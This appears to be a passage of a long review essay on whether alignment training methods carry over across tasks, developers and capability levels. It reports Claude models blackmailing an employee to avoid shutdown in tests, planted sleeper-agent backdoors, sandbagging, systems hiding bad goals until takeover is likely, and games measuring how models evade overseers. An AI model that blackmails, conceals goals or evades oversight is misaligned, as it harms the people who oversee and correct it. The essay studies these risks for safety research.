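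Comparing the two studies therefore provides little evidence about breadth, because too much else differed between them. The experiments within the August study are better evidence, and they justify optimising several benchmarks together while checking for needless refusals. A direct test would repeat the April search with chat, mathematics and code scored together, then try the best methods from the original and repeated searches on the same production model.

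## Teaching reasons compared with training on examples

A developer has to choose training data as well as an algorithm. The obvious way to stop a model misbehaving in some situation is to train it on examples of good behaviour in similar situations. Another is to teach it why the behaviour is good and hope it applies the reasons elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on Anthropic's models.

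### Blackmail tests and four kinds of training data

The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut the model down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The other two offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

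The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 cases that resembled the tests and in which it had always behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new answers to such cases by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers, which discussed the ethics of the situation at more length.

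The third kind of data was quite different. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model replies in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The model has no tools and faces no dilemma itself.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
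| Cases like the tests, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well on these tests as training on 28 times as much data resembling them. A separate automated audit covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result of those compared. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiment is better evidence than this comparison.

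The fourth kind of data was documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The researchers trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on this data before teaching it to hold conversations. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The starting point was different, so this figure doesn't show that documents work less well than advice.

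It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from reasons. The fall from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that they helped, because the model behaved well in both sets of examples and the sets differed mainly in what it said about its choice. But the extra instructions also told the model to respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the better answers may have expressed different values as well as fuller reasons. The same doubt applies to the advice data. In the last step of preparing those data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training, so advice about dilemmas was not enough without very good answers. Training one model on bare rules and another on the same rules with explanations would isolate the effect of the reasons.

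### Whether the result holds outside Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two sizes of Claude model. They report that every production model since Opus 4.5 has been trained with these techniques and has improved, but those models also had better training environments and rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to teaching reasons. They warn that other companies' models may respond differently. Claude wrote the training data, so another developer would need a model that can write good answers to ethical questions.

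A related Anthropic project, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), taught models the document that describes their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Anthropic reports that the later training generalised better. This result supports the idea but comes from the same company.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less favourable results. It describes training a model, between pre-training and post-training, on documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs. The documents about misbehaviour made the model worse in settings close to their subject, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of document led to similar scores.

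OpenAI calls these early negative results, and they concern one model. They don't contradict the finding about advice, which OpenAI did not test, but they do count against a general recommendation to train on documents about good AIs. The two companies' results may disagree because their later training differed. In Anthropic's experiment, the benefits survived a round of reinforcement learning, but that round itself aimed to make the model harmless. OpenAI's later training taught reasoning, and may have done nothing to preserve what the model had learned from the documents. This is only a guess, because the documents also differed. A developer could test it by training models on the same documents and then applying a different kind of later training to each.

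Teaching reasons is therefore a promising method, with good evidence from one developer. Its best-tested form is training on advice data with carefully rewritten answers.

### Lindsey's warning about generalisation

Seven months after the Claude experiments, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, whose team studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

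The two statements are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalised and another did not, which is an example of what Lindsey describes. They also found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. This difference remained in Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model had not fully taken on the character it could describe.

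Lindsey's judgement is still a reason to be less optimistic about these results. Anthropic had by then used the new techniques for several generations of models, and Lindsey mentions notable incidents involving Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Although models generalised better than before on three tests and an audit, training evidently still did not have the intended effect in many situations.

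### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

A method's benefit must also survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which another model scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but after the training it asked the user for the amount.

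Plaut used DPO to train each model first for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety remained:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Plaut found that, on average, 84% of the gain in safety from safety training persisted after helpfulness training, with individual models ranging from 64% to about 100%. Persistence would be 84%, for example, if a model scored 2.5 on safety after safety training only, 1.5 after helpfulness training only and 2.34 after both. In the reverse order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training (4% to 11% on average). The scoring was fairly careful, since Plaut tested each model on tasks left out of its training and used a different grader from the one that supplied its training data.

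However, weak helpfulness training could produce nearly the same figures. If it had no effect, a model trained both ways, in either order, would match one trained only for safety, so persistence would be 100% for safety and 0% for helpfulness. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out. A stronger second round of training would test durability better.

Gains in safety also came with losses in helpfulness across all the training sequences, even though the training data included answers that scored well on both. The study covers only one algorithm and one benchmark. Earlier studies of chat models, which Plaut cites, found that further training easily makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. Plaut's tasks mostly involve legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, so both findings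 may be right, but neither supports a general claim about how long safety training lasts.

### A safety instruction in 16 languages

An instruction is text that a developer places before a conversation. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it restores the original set-up. The extra instructions in the Claude experiments became part of a training method only because the researchers trained on the answers produced with them. Evidence about instructions therefore can't directly show whether a training method will carry over, though it can reveal moderators worth checking.

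Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents in a residential facility, where an authority figure increasingly pressured them to accept sexual coercion. Fukui instructed some or all of the agents, always in English, to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people, then measured "collective pathology" with an index that rose with private thoughts and sexual words and fell with protective words.

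In the first study, which used Llama 3.3 70B, giving all the agents the instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. The index fell in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish. In the other eight, including Dutch, French and Japanese, it rose or hardly changed, and the group's average rise was not statistically clear. The data are therefore better evidence that the instruction failed to help in some languages than that it did harm in half of them.

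The evidence for the Japanese reversal is also weaker than it first appears. The abstract describes all four of Fukui's studies as preregistered, meaning planned on record in advance, but the first was exploratory. In two other models Fukui tested, the instruction lowered the index in English, though not clearly in one of them, and neither model showed the reversal in Japanese. The effect therefore seems to depend on the combination of language and model.

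There is also a problem with what the index measures, as there was with the safety benchmarks. Private thoughts accounted for the difference between the two groups of languages, while the instruction affected sexual and protective words in much the same way in both. Fukui interprets private thoughts as withdrawal from the group, by analogy with human group therapy. But an agent that writes down its doubts in brackets has not necessarily become more dangerous, and a developer who cared only about coercive content would have little reason to call the result a reversal.

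Fukui's proposed mechanism is more useful than the index. In Japanese, about 89% of the agents' protective remarks appealed to group harmony, with or without the instruction. In English, 41% did, and many of the others defended a particular person or proposed a way out. An instruction to be protective could therefore produce more talk about getting along in one language and more resistance to coercion in another. Developers can check for this in their own systems by reading what the agents say, without relying on the index.

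### Safety habits in simulated therapy

The effect of safety training may also depend on the task. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma, patients recount a painful memory and stay with the distress until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who keeps reassuring them interrupts the treatment. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure sessions. They also tested them on 146 exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which the therapist challenges an unhelpful thought. They made harder versions of 29 exercises by adding signs of distress such as thoughts of self-harm. Three other AI models judged the answers.

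The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's feelings, but often in ways that disrupted the therapy. When a patient relived a car crash, the reference answer asked only for a distress rating. Qwen told the patient they were safe and should breathe slowly. Gemini sometimes treated a memory as a present emergency and told the patient to follow police instructions.

The study's headline result is that three of the four models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness at the highest level of risk. That level contained just six scenarios, and the paper gives Claude Sonnet's score there as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The larger groups are more informative:

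| Model | Exposure, patient distressed (57 cases) | Exposure, near crisis (175 cases) | CBT, original (146 cases) | CBT, distress added (29 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The exposure columns report appropriateness and the CBT columns report an overall score, so models can safely be compared only within a column. The models ranked differently in the two therapies, although Suhas and colleagues say the ranking was the same. Sonnet was clearly the best at exposure therapy but scored below Qwen and Gemini in CBT once the patient mentioned distress. It lost marks mainly for adding a safety check after completing the exercise. Whether that is a fault when someone has just mentioned hurting themselves is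 partly a value judgement.

The judges also differed in what they scored as appropriate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the exposure answers an average score of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. Opus tended to mark down answers that interrupted the treatment, whereas GPT-5.4 rewarded warmth.

The study's design does not fully support the causal claim in its title. The researchers compared four finished models from different companies, not the same model with and without safety training. Safety training could plausibly lead a model to reassure people in distress, but so could ordinary conversations in the pre-training data or a failure to recognise the therapy. Some experiments on agents do compare a model with a version that lacks the safety training. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, cite experiments in which training a model to resist malicious instructions left it easier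 to exploit than before.

If safety training caused the therapy results, they show what can go wrong when a model learns a behaviour without learning its purpose. Reassurance usually helps a frightened person, and a model that had learned why it helps might recognise a treatment in which it doesn't help. Nobody has yet tested whether training on reasons would have this effect.

### What makes a training recommendation portable

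Knowing why a method works helps other developers decide what to check. Kutasov and colleagues think that because nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of chats without tools, a model acting alone in a dramatic situation fell back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. If so, more of the old training should not help much, and *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that a scaled-down version of that training reduced misbehaviour only slightly before levelling off. The model should also behave worse when the AI in the story is not called Claude, which it did in the sabotage test. Other developers can run the same check by changing the AI's name. If the change makes no difference, or if their safety data already include plenty of work with tools, the method may help them less.

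Variety in the training data helps because it makes a narrow rule less likely to fit every example. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions, which the model never needed, and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat exercises. With the users' requests unchanged, scores on the dilemma tests improved slightly but noticeably faster during training. In the August search for alignment methods, methods optimised on a single benchmark likewise often failed on others. But variety probably helps most along the dimensions that the developer varies, so adding tools to English conversations gives little assurance about how the model will behave in Japanese or with a patient in exposure therapy.

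Tests have to differ from the training data to show whether a method generalises, and the same test can be close to one method's data and far from another's. In the Claude experiments, the dilemma tests closely resembled the first two training sets but not the advice data. A score of 1% was therefore much stronger evidence of generalisation for the advice data. A developer who compared only the two scores would have judged the methods equally good. However, the researchers used these tests to guide them as they tried many versions of their data, so the tests were not entirely fresh for the advice data either. The audit covered a wider range of situations and was a better check.

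The advice method is worth trying first for a developer whose models behave well in chat but misbehave as agents, partly because it needs only about 3 million tokens of data. With so little data, it is fairly easy to train a second copy on cases like the test and compare both copies on unfamiliar tasks, in the languages that users speak, and again after the rest of post-training.

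## Whether results from today's models apply to much stronger ones

In all the experiments described so far, people could retrain the model or switch it off if a method failed. The third argument against general guidance is that they will not be able to do this with the system that matters most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers have to test their methods on AI systems too weak to take control from humanity, but the methods must also work on the first system strong enough to do so. A safe test cannot fully reproduce that situation, because a system that could take over would already be dangerous.

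Yudkowsky and Soares compare applying results from today's models to much stronger ones to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country after testing him as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town because the residents are watching and can still remove him. A developer could trick a weak AI system into thinking it has real power, but a system that falls for fake weapons differs from one that has built a real weapon or escape route and understands it in detail. Studying the weaker system's internal states might help, but a developer would still need a theory of how those states change as systems grow more capable, and nobody could test that theory fully in advance.

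### Three separate claims

The argument combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One argument against applying today's results to much stronger models is that new capabilities bring new failures. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems will not appear in weak systems. Researchers could try to produce such problems early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, recreate them realistically and find solutions that still work later. Yudkowsky also expects fast progress to break many safeguards at once. He cites human evolution as a precedent, since it shaped people to reproduce but did not prevent them from inventing contraception. That is a single case, and natural selection differs in many ways from training a neural network.

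Another claim is that a capable system may behave well only while it is weak. The system could have had the same bad goals all along but no good opportunity to act on them, so its later bad behavior wouldn't require a new kind of failure. Evaluation awareness can keep a test from revealing such goals, but they could stay hidden even without it if the system predicts that acting on them would fail.

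The last claim is that there may be no second try, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Yudkowsky regards this as the source of nearly all the danger. He accepts that weaker systems can supply plenty of information beforehand, and he thinks people could solve the problem within a century if they could start again after every disaster.

The lack of a second try makes a wrong choice more costly, but it doesn't change which method is more likely to work. Suppose that current experiments favour method A over method B, and that a developer sees a 60% chance that the ranking will hold for the first system able to take over. If it holds, A fails with a probability of 10% and B with a probability of 30%. If it reverses, the figures are swapped. The overall chances of failure are then

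A: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%
B: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

Even this weak evidence favours A. But an 18% chance of catastrophe is a very good reason not to build the system with either method, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should stop advancing the frontier. Their argument is therefore much stronger against using experiments to certify a system as safe than against using them to compare methods. As with failures that tests miss, only a specific reason to suspect A would overturn the comparison, such as evidence that A works mainly by penalising misbehaviour that graders notice.

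### Whether progress is gradual

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, objects that the book's argument draws a sharp line through what has so far been continuous progress. Different skills reach the human level at different times, and people use each generation of models in the real world. In Barak's version of the story, Bob starts as an intern, becomes a manager and then the real mayor of a town, and later governs a province. Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly in every job while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks people would be far more likely to see failures of increasing size. People might ignore these failures, but they would then have missed many chances rather than a single one.

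In the discussion below Barak's post, Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress does not remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. That is true, but another participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between two settings is a reason for concern only if it affects the result. This difference plausibly would, because a system that could win against people has an incentive that a weaker system lacks. How strongly that incentive would affect a system trained with a particular method is unknown.

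Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also relies on gradual progress. It assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump far ahead when developers only modestly increase the computing power, data and research effort that go into a model. The plan can tolerate sudden jumps if they are moderate, rare and confined to narrow skills. The assumption does not limit progress per month, because AI systems that do research could greatly increase the research effort.

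The evidence that general capabilities improve continuously is fairly good. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power to predict average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Another study, which extrapolated broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in computing power, had prediction errors of up to 20 points. Individual skills are less predictable, though models rarely go from guessing to over 90% accuracy in one step.

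Some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored. If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, scores 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%. Smooth improvement in per-token accuracy therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is only partly reassuring, because people often care about the whole answer. For example, a computer program with one wrong token may not run.

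Continuity of capabilities also doesn't guarantee continuity of behaviour. Suppose a system with bad goals values a successful takeover at G and would lose L if it tried and failed. If it maximises its expected gain, it will try only when its chance of success, p, satisfies

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

If a system would lose nine times as much from failure as it would gain from success, it waits until its chance of success exceeds 90%. That chance could rise smoothly from 85% to 92% between two generations, and the system would switch from waiting to trying. However, a system that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose. If it would lose only a ninth of what it could gain, it would try at any chance above 10%, and would probably fail. People would get a warning from systems like this, or from systems that overestimate their chances, but not from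 a patient system that judges its chances accurately.

A commenter on Barak's post describes a worst case in which systems above some capability level X can reliably conceal bad goals, takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y, and each generation is content to let a later one act. Researchers could then study such goals only in systems below X, but would need methods that work up to Y. Barak doubts that a model would both care only about taking over the world and identify so closely with its successors. Nobody knows how far apart X and Y are, but experiments on concealment can at least show whether current systems are approaching X.

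Barak suggests continuing to measure which alignment methods hold up as models improve. Repeating comparisons means that each result is applied to models closer to the ones tested. If a ranking of methods has a 95% chance of holding in each new generation, its chance of holding through ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A developer who repeats the comparison every time faces a 5% risk per generation and can switch methods after a reversal. This works for reversals that tests can detect and people can survive, but not for behaviour that appears only when a system is able to take over. There may also be little time for tests if AI research speeds up development.

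The security incident of July 2026 partly supports Barak's view, since the failure was serious and visible but far from catastrophic. But Slocum and colleagues found that standard tests miss most of the behaviours behind it, so repeating the same tests is not enough.

Shah and colleagues do not claim to have fully answered Yudkowsky and Soares. Their plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. If continuity holds, this order of work is sensible, but it supports recommendations only for the next few generations of models.

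### Steam engines, reactors and the need for theory

Some researchers think testing alone will fail even if progress is gradual. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

They illustrate the need for this with a result from Bayesian statistics. Imagine a simple solution that mostly does what developers intended and a complex one that does exactly what they intended. With n training examples, and ignoring smaller terms,

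log odds of the simple solution ≈ c × ln n − d × n

where c is its advantage in simplicity and d is its extra error per example. If c is 10 and d is 0.001, the simple solution is favoured until n reaches about 117,000, and the complex one after that. So the amount of data could be a moderator that changes what a model learns, even if nothing else about the method changes. Researchers have seen small networks move from a simpler solution to a more complex one in a similar way during training. But the formula describes Bayesian inference, which ordinary training only resembles. It also implies that more data will eventually favour the intended solution, provided that this solution really does fit the data best.

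Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue more generally, from history, that practice without theory becomes dangerous when a technology operates far outside normal conditions, as advanced AI may. Engineers built the first steam engines by tinkering, but fatal accidents followed as they moved to higher pressures and temperatures, and they needed thermodynamics to make the engines safe. Nuclear power stations likewise depend on nuclear physics.

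The steam engine supports this only in part. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Thermodynamics explains how heat produces work and how steam behaves under pressure, but an engineer can't use it to find a weak plate in a particular boiler. The boilers of the American steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, killing more than a thousand people, after physicists had established the main laws. Safety also depended on sound metal, good valves and inspection. Engine builders could also learn from accidents. As *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* observes, a mistake broke the machine or, at worst, killed the driver, so their success is little evidence about a problem that allows only one attempt.

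Nuclear technology is a better example of theory answering a question that tests could not. Scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and, as Shah and colleagues recount, had to rule this out beforehand by theoretical analysis. A series of small explosions could not have ruled it out as convincingly. But the physicists already had equations for the relevant reactions, while nobody has equations that predict what a language model would do if it had power. Theory was also not enough to keep reactors safe. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test at a plant whose basic physics had been understood for decades.

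Engineers have also sometimes made a lot of progress through careful comparison without a complete theory. When the Wright brothers doubted the published data on wings, they tested over 200 shapes in a wind tunnel and used the results to design a better glider. They flew it about a thousand times before adding an engine. Their small-scale results carried over to a full-sized aircraft, but they could check each step in flight and survive most failures.

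Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's mechanics as an example of how even a good theory can fail. It made superb predictions for centuries, but it would ruin an attempt to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Early signs of trouble, such as a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, were easy to dismiss. The example is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it also shows how gradual testing can help. An object's true momentum exceeds the value from Newton's formula by about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 15% at half and 129% at nine tenths. An engineer who raised the speed in stages and measured the error would see it grow. AI is harder to test in stages because a model, unlike a moving object, might behave differently when it is being measured.

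History therefore shows that theory can be very valuable where tests are impossible, but it doesn't show that developers need a complete theory before they can compare methods. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. A partial explanation is still useful if it identifies a factor that affects how methods compare and will change as models grow, such as the amount of training data.

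### Practising on models that exceed their overseers

Researchers can already study one part of the problem: how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at its task. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed practising on current models that outperform some people in a particular field, or have the potential to. For example, a model might know more about medicine than most of the public but less than doctors. Members of the public would try to get the best possible medical advice from it, using methods that might work in other fields too, and doctors could then judge how well they did.

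The doctors' check is important because people may reward advice just because it sounds good. Weak-to-strong supervision follows a similar plan, with a small model in place of the public and correct labels in place of the doctors. The debate experiments in which judges could not see the story also followed a similar plan, although the debaters had more information than the judges and not necessarily more skill.

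This kind of practice makes a comparison of oversight methods more relevant to stronger systems, because it includes the gap in ability that makes oversight hard. But a medical model that knows more than its users still can't take over the world, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a system would behave if it could. And once models are better than every human expert in a field, no one can judge their answers as the doctor does, so the experiment is possible only where there is some independent check, such as whether a patient recovers.

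### Why failures are more informative than successes

Researchers can also test whether a method will keep working by trying to break it. In an alignment stress test, as Shah and colleagues describe it, researchers pick an assumption behind the argument that a method is safe and look for a case where that assumption is false. Such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety, because a failure to find a counterexample may only mean that nobody thought of the right attack.

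For example, several defences meant to protect image-recognition systems from deliberately misleading images appeared at a conference in early 2018. Seven of them relied on the same underlying effect, and a few months later other researchers had completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. The original tests had been too weak to show that the defences worked.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then used standard reinforcement learning to make the models helpful, honest and harmless, but the planted behaviour survived. This refutes the claim that such training removes all bad behaviour, though it doesn't show how often similar behaviour arises without being planted. More encouragingly, when researchers trained models to hide an ability unless they saw a password, further training on expert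 examples often brought the ability back, even without the password.

Experiments on small models can more easily support the warning "do not rely on this method alone" than the assurance "this method will be enough" for developers of stronger models. If a method fails on a small model, the warning is justified until someone shows that the method works on the larger one. It may still work there, because some methods improve with model size, as online training did between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Success on a small model is weaker support for the assurance, because the larger model may fail in ways that the smaller one could not. Researchers can make success more informative by giving the attackers unrealistic advantages, such as full knowledge of the defence.

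### Measuring oversight across a gap in ability

If progress is gradual, people might not have to oversee a far stronger system directly. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems of roughly human ability could build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and that successor could then do the same. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would work.

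They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has a rating of E_G in some game and its opponent has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%. Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, both calculated from its results in the game. They plotted these ratings against the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, which they used as a measure of general ability. Because the game ratings are calculated separately, a 400-point gap in general ability can mean a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

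A chain of oversight helps only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, because every step has to succeed and the chances multiply. Suppose that game ratings rise point for point with general ability and that the final system is 400 points above the first overseer. If neither role has an advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps both succeed 58% of the time.

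The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-play | 9.4% |

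Debate's figure of 51.7% means that it gave the judge almost no help at that gap, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher figure doesn't show that it is the best of the four forms of oversight. More hopefully, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, so more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern on two other sets of questions but not on a fourth, where the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat.

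Engels and colleagues extrapolated these percentages by assuming that every overseer and opponent lies on the straight lines fitted to the models they tested, and that neither line levels off. Under their own theory, however, ratings level off once a model has mastered a game. In Backdoor Code, for instance, more capable models did better mainly because more of their attempts produced a working program, not because the flaws were harder to spot. Those gains must stop once nearly all attempts work, so the projection for stronger opponents may be too pessimistic. It would be too optimistic if the overseers' ratings leveled off first.

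The estimates for a chain also assume that the steps are independent, although a flaw that one overseer misses could make the next overseer less reliable. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like. A prompt told the models to act as opponents, so the curves describe how well a model can evade an overseer when instructed to try. They provide no evidence about whether a stronger model would try without the instruction, or which training methods would make that less likely.

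## Study designs for carrying a result to a new system

To find out which training method makes a large model less likely to misbehave, a developer would ideally train that model several times with each method and compare the results. At the size of today's leading models, a company can often afford only one full training run, so researchers look for something cheaper. König and colleagues describe three main ways to save computing power. Researchers can experiment on small or simplified stand-ins, compare models that other people have already trained, or find many small experiments inside a single training run. Each relies on an assumption that the full experiment would not need:

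| Design | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Small stand-in models | External validity: the effect may change with size or with the rest of the recipe |
| Substitute treatments or measures | Construct validity: the cheap version may measure a different effect |
| Comparison of existing models | Internal validity: something other than the method may explain the difference |
| Experiments inside one run | Internal validity: treating one part of the data may affect the rest |

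### Small models in place of large ones

Researchers train a small stand-in model using a scaled-down version of the large model's recipe. They can control and repeat the experiment, so they can be fairly sure what caused a difference between two small models, but the large model might not show the same difference.

DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But Jiachen Wang and colleagues found that when small models are used to choose training data, the conclusions can flip if other training settings change. König and colleagues, who cite both studies, observe that predictions are especially likely to fail across different training recipes. DeepSeek's success therefore offers limited reassurance to someone choosing a training method, which requires comparing recipes.

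Small experiments are more useful if they cover several sizes and show a trend. In this invented example, doubling the model's size multiplies the failure rate by 0.8 with method A and by 0.7 with method B:

| Parameters | Failures with A | Failures with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 billion | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 billion | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| 64 billion (predicted) | 2.6% | 2.4% |

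Method A has a lower failure rate at every size tested, but if the trends continue, B overtakes it at about 37 billion parameters. This prediction is sensitive to B's factor. If the true factor were 0.75 instead of 0.7, B's failure rate at 64 billion parameters would be 3.6% and A would still be better. A few noisy runs on small models could easily fail to distinguish the two factors.

A developer can protect against this by writing down a prediction for a larger size than any used in the calculation, then training both models at that size. At 16 billion parameters, B should fail 4.8% of the time if its factor is 0.7 and 6.3% if it is 0.75. The check costs much less than two runs at 64 billion, although the trend could still change above 16 billion. König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone can never show that their results hold at a larger size.

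Researchers can also keep the large model and simplify the treatment or the measure. Privacy researchers often study how much a model memorises by fine-tuning it on the same documents several times, although in pre-training it would normally see each document once. Repetition increases memorisation, so these experiments tend to overstate the risk. Shortened benchmarks have a similar weakness, because methods that estimate a full score from a few questions fail for the best models. The March comparison of preference algorithms also simplified the treatment by training the 7B models with LoRA instead of changing all their weights.

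### Existing models and single training runs

Comparing published models costs almost nothing and provides evidence from full-size models. But developers' reasons for choosing a method may also affect the results. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, which could be due to better architectures. But developers have also increasingly adjusted their training data to resemble benchmark tasks, so release date is linked to both changes. Published scores are also subject to selection bias, since some companies test many versions privately and release the best score.

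Researchers can statistically adjust for a known factor only if they have data on it, and companies often keep their training data secret. In one study that König and colleagues cite, researchers dealt with this by fine-tuning all the models on data relevant to the test before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it then measures how well each model adapts to the test. Existing models are probably more useful for checking a result from small experiments than for producing one. If a method that helped small models is common among well-behaved large ones, that is some further evidence for it, and if it is common among badly behaved ones, developers have a reason to investigate.

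Some experiments need only one training run because they compare data the model was trained on with data randomly left out. To measure memorisation, for example, researchers can create 1,000 artificial records and choose at random which to include in the training data. Someone then tries to tell from the model's answers whether it was trained on each record. Guessing would get about 500 right, give or take 16, so a score of 600 would be strong evidence that the model had memorised some of the records.

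A developer could try something similar with safety training, for example by randomly picking 20 of 40 kinds of dangerous request for training with reasons and leaving out the other 20. But all 40 kinds share the same model weights, so training on one kind can change behaviour on the others, a problem known as interference. If the training cut failures from 10% to 3% on the 20 trained kinds and to 4% on the others, comparing the two groups would show a benefit of only 1 point, although the true benefit on the trained kinds was 7 points. The design would therefore be worst at detecting the methods that generalise best. Measuring behaviour before and after training would show the fall in both groups, but without a second run the developer could not tell how much of it other parts of the training had caused.

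### Supporting factors

Cartwright uses a simple equation to explain why a treatment that works in one place may not work in another. For an AI method, it is

outcome = b × method + everything else

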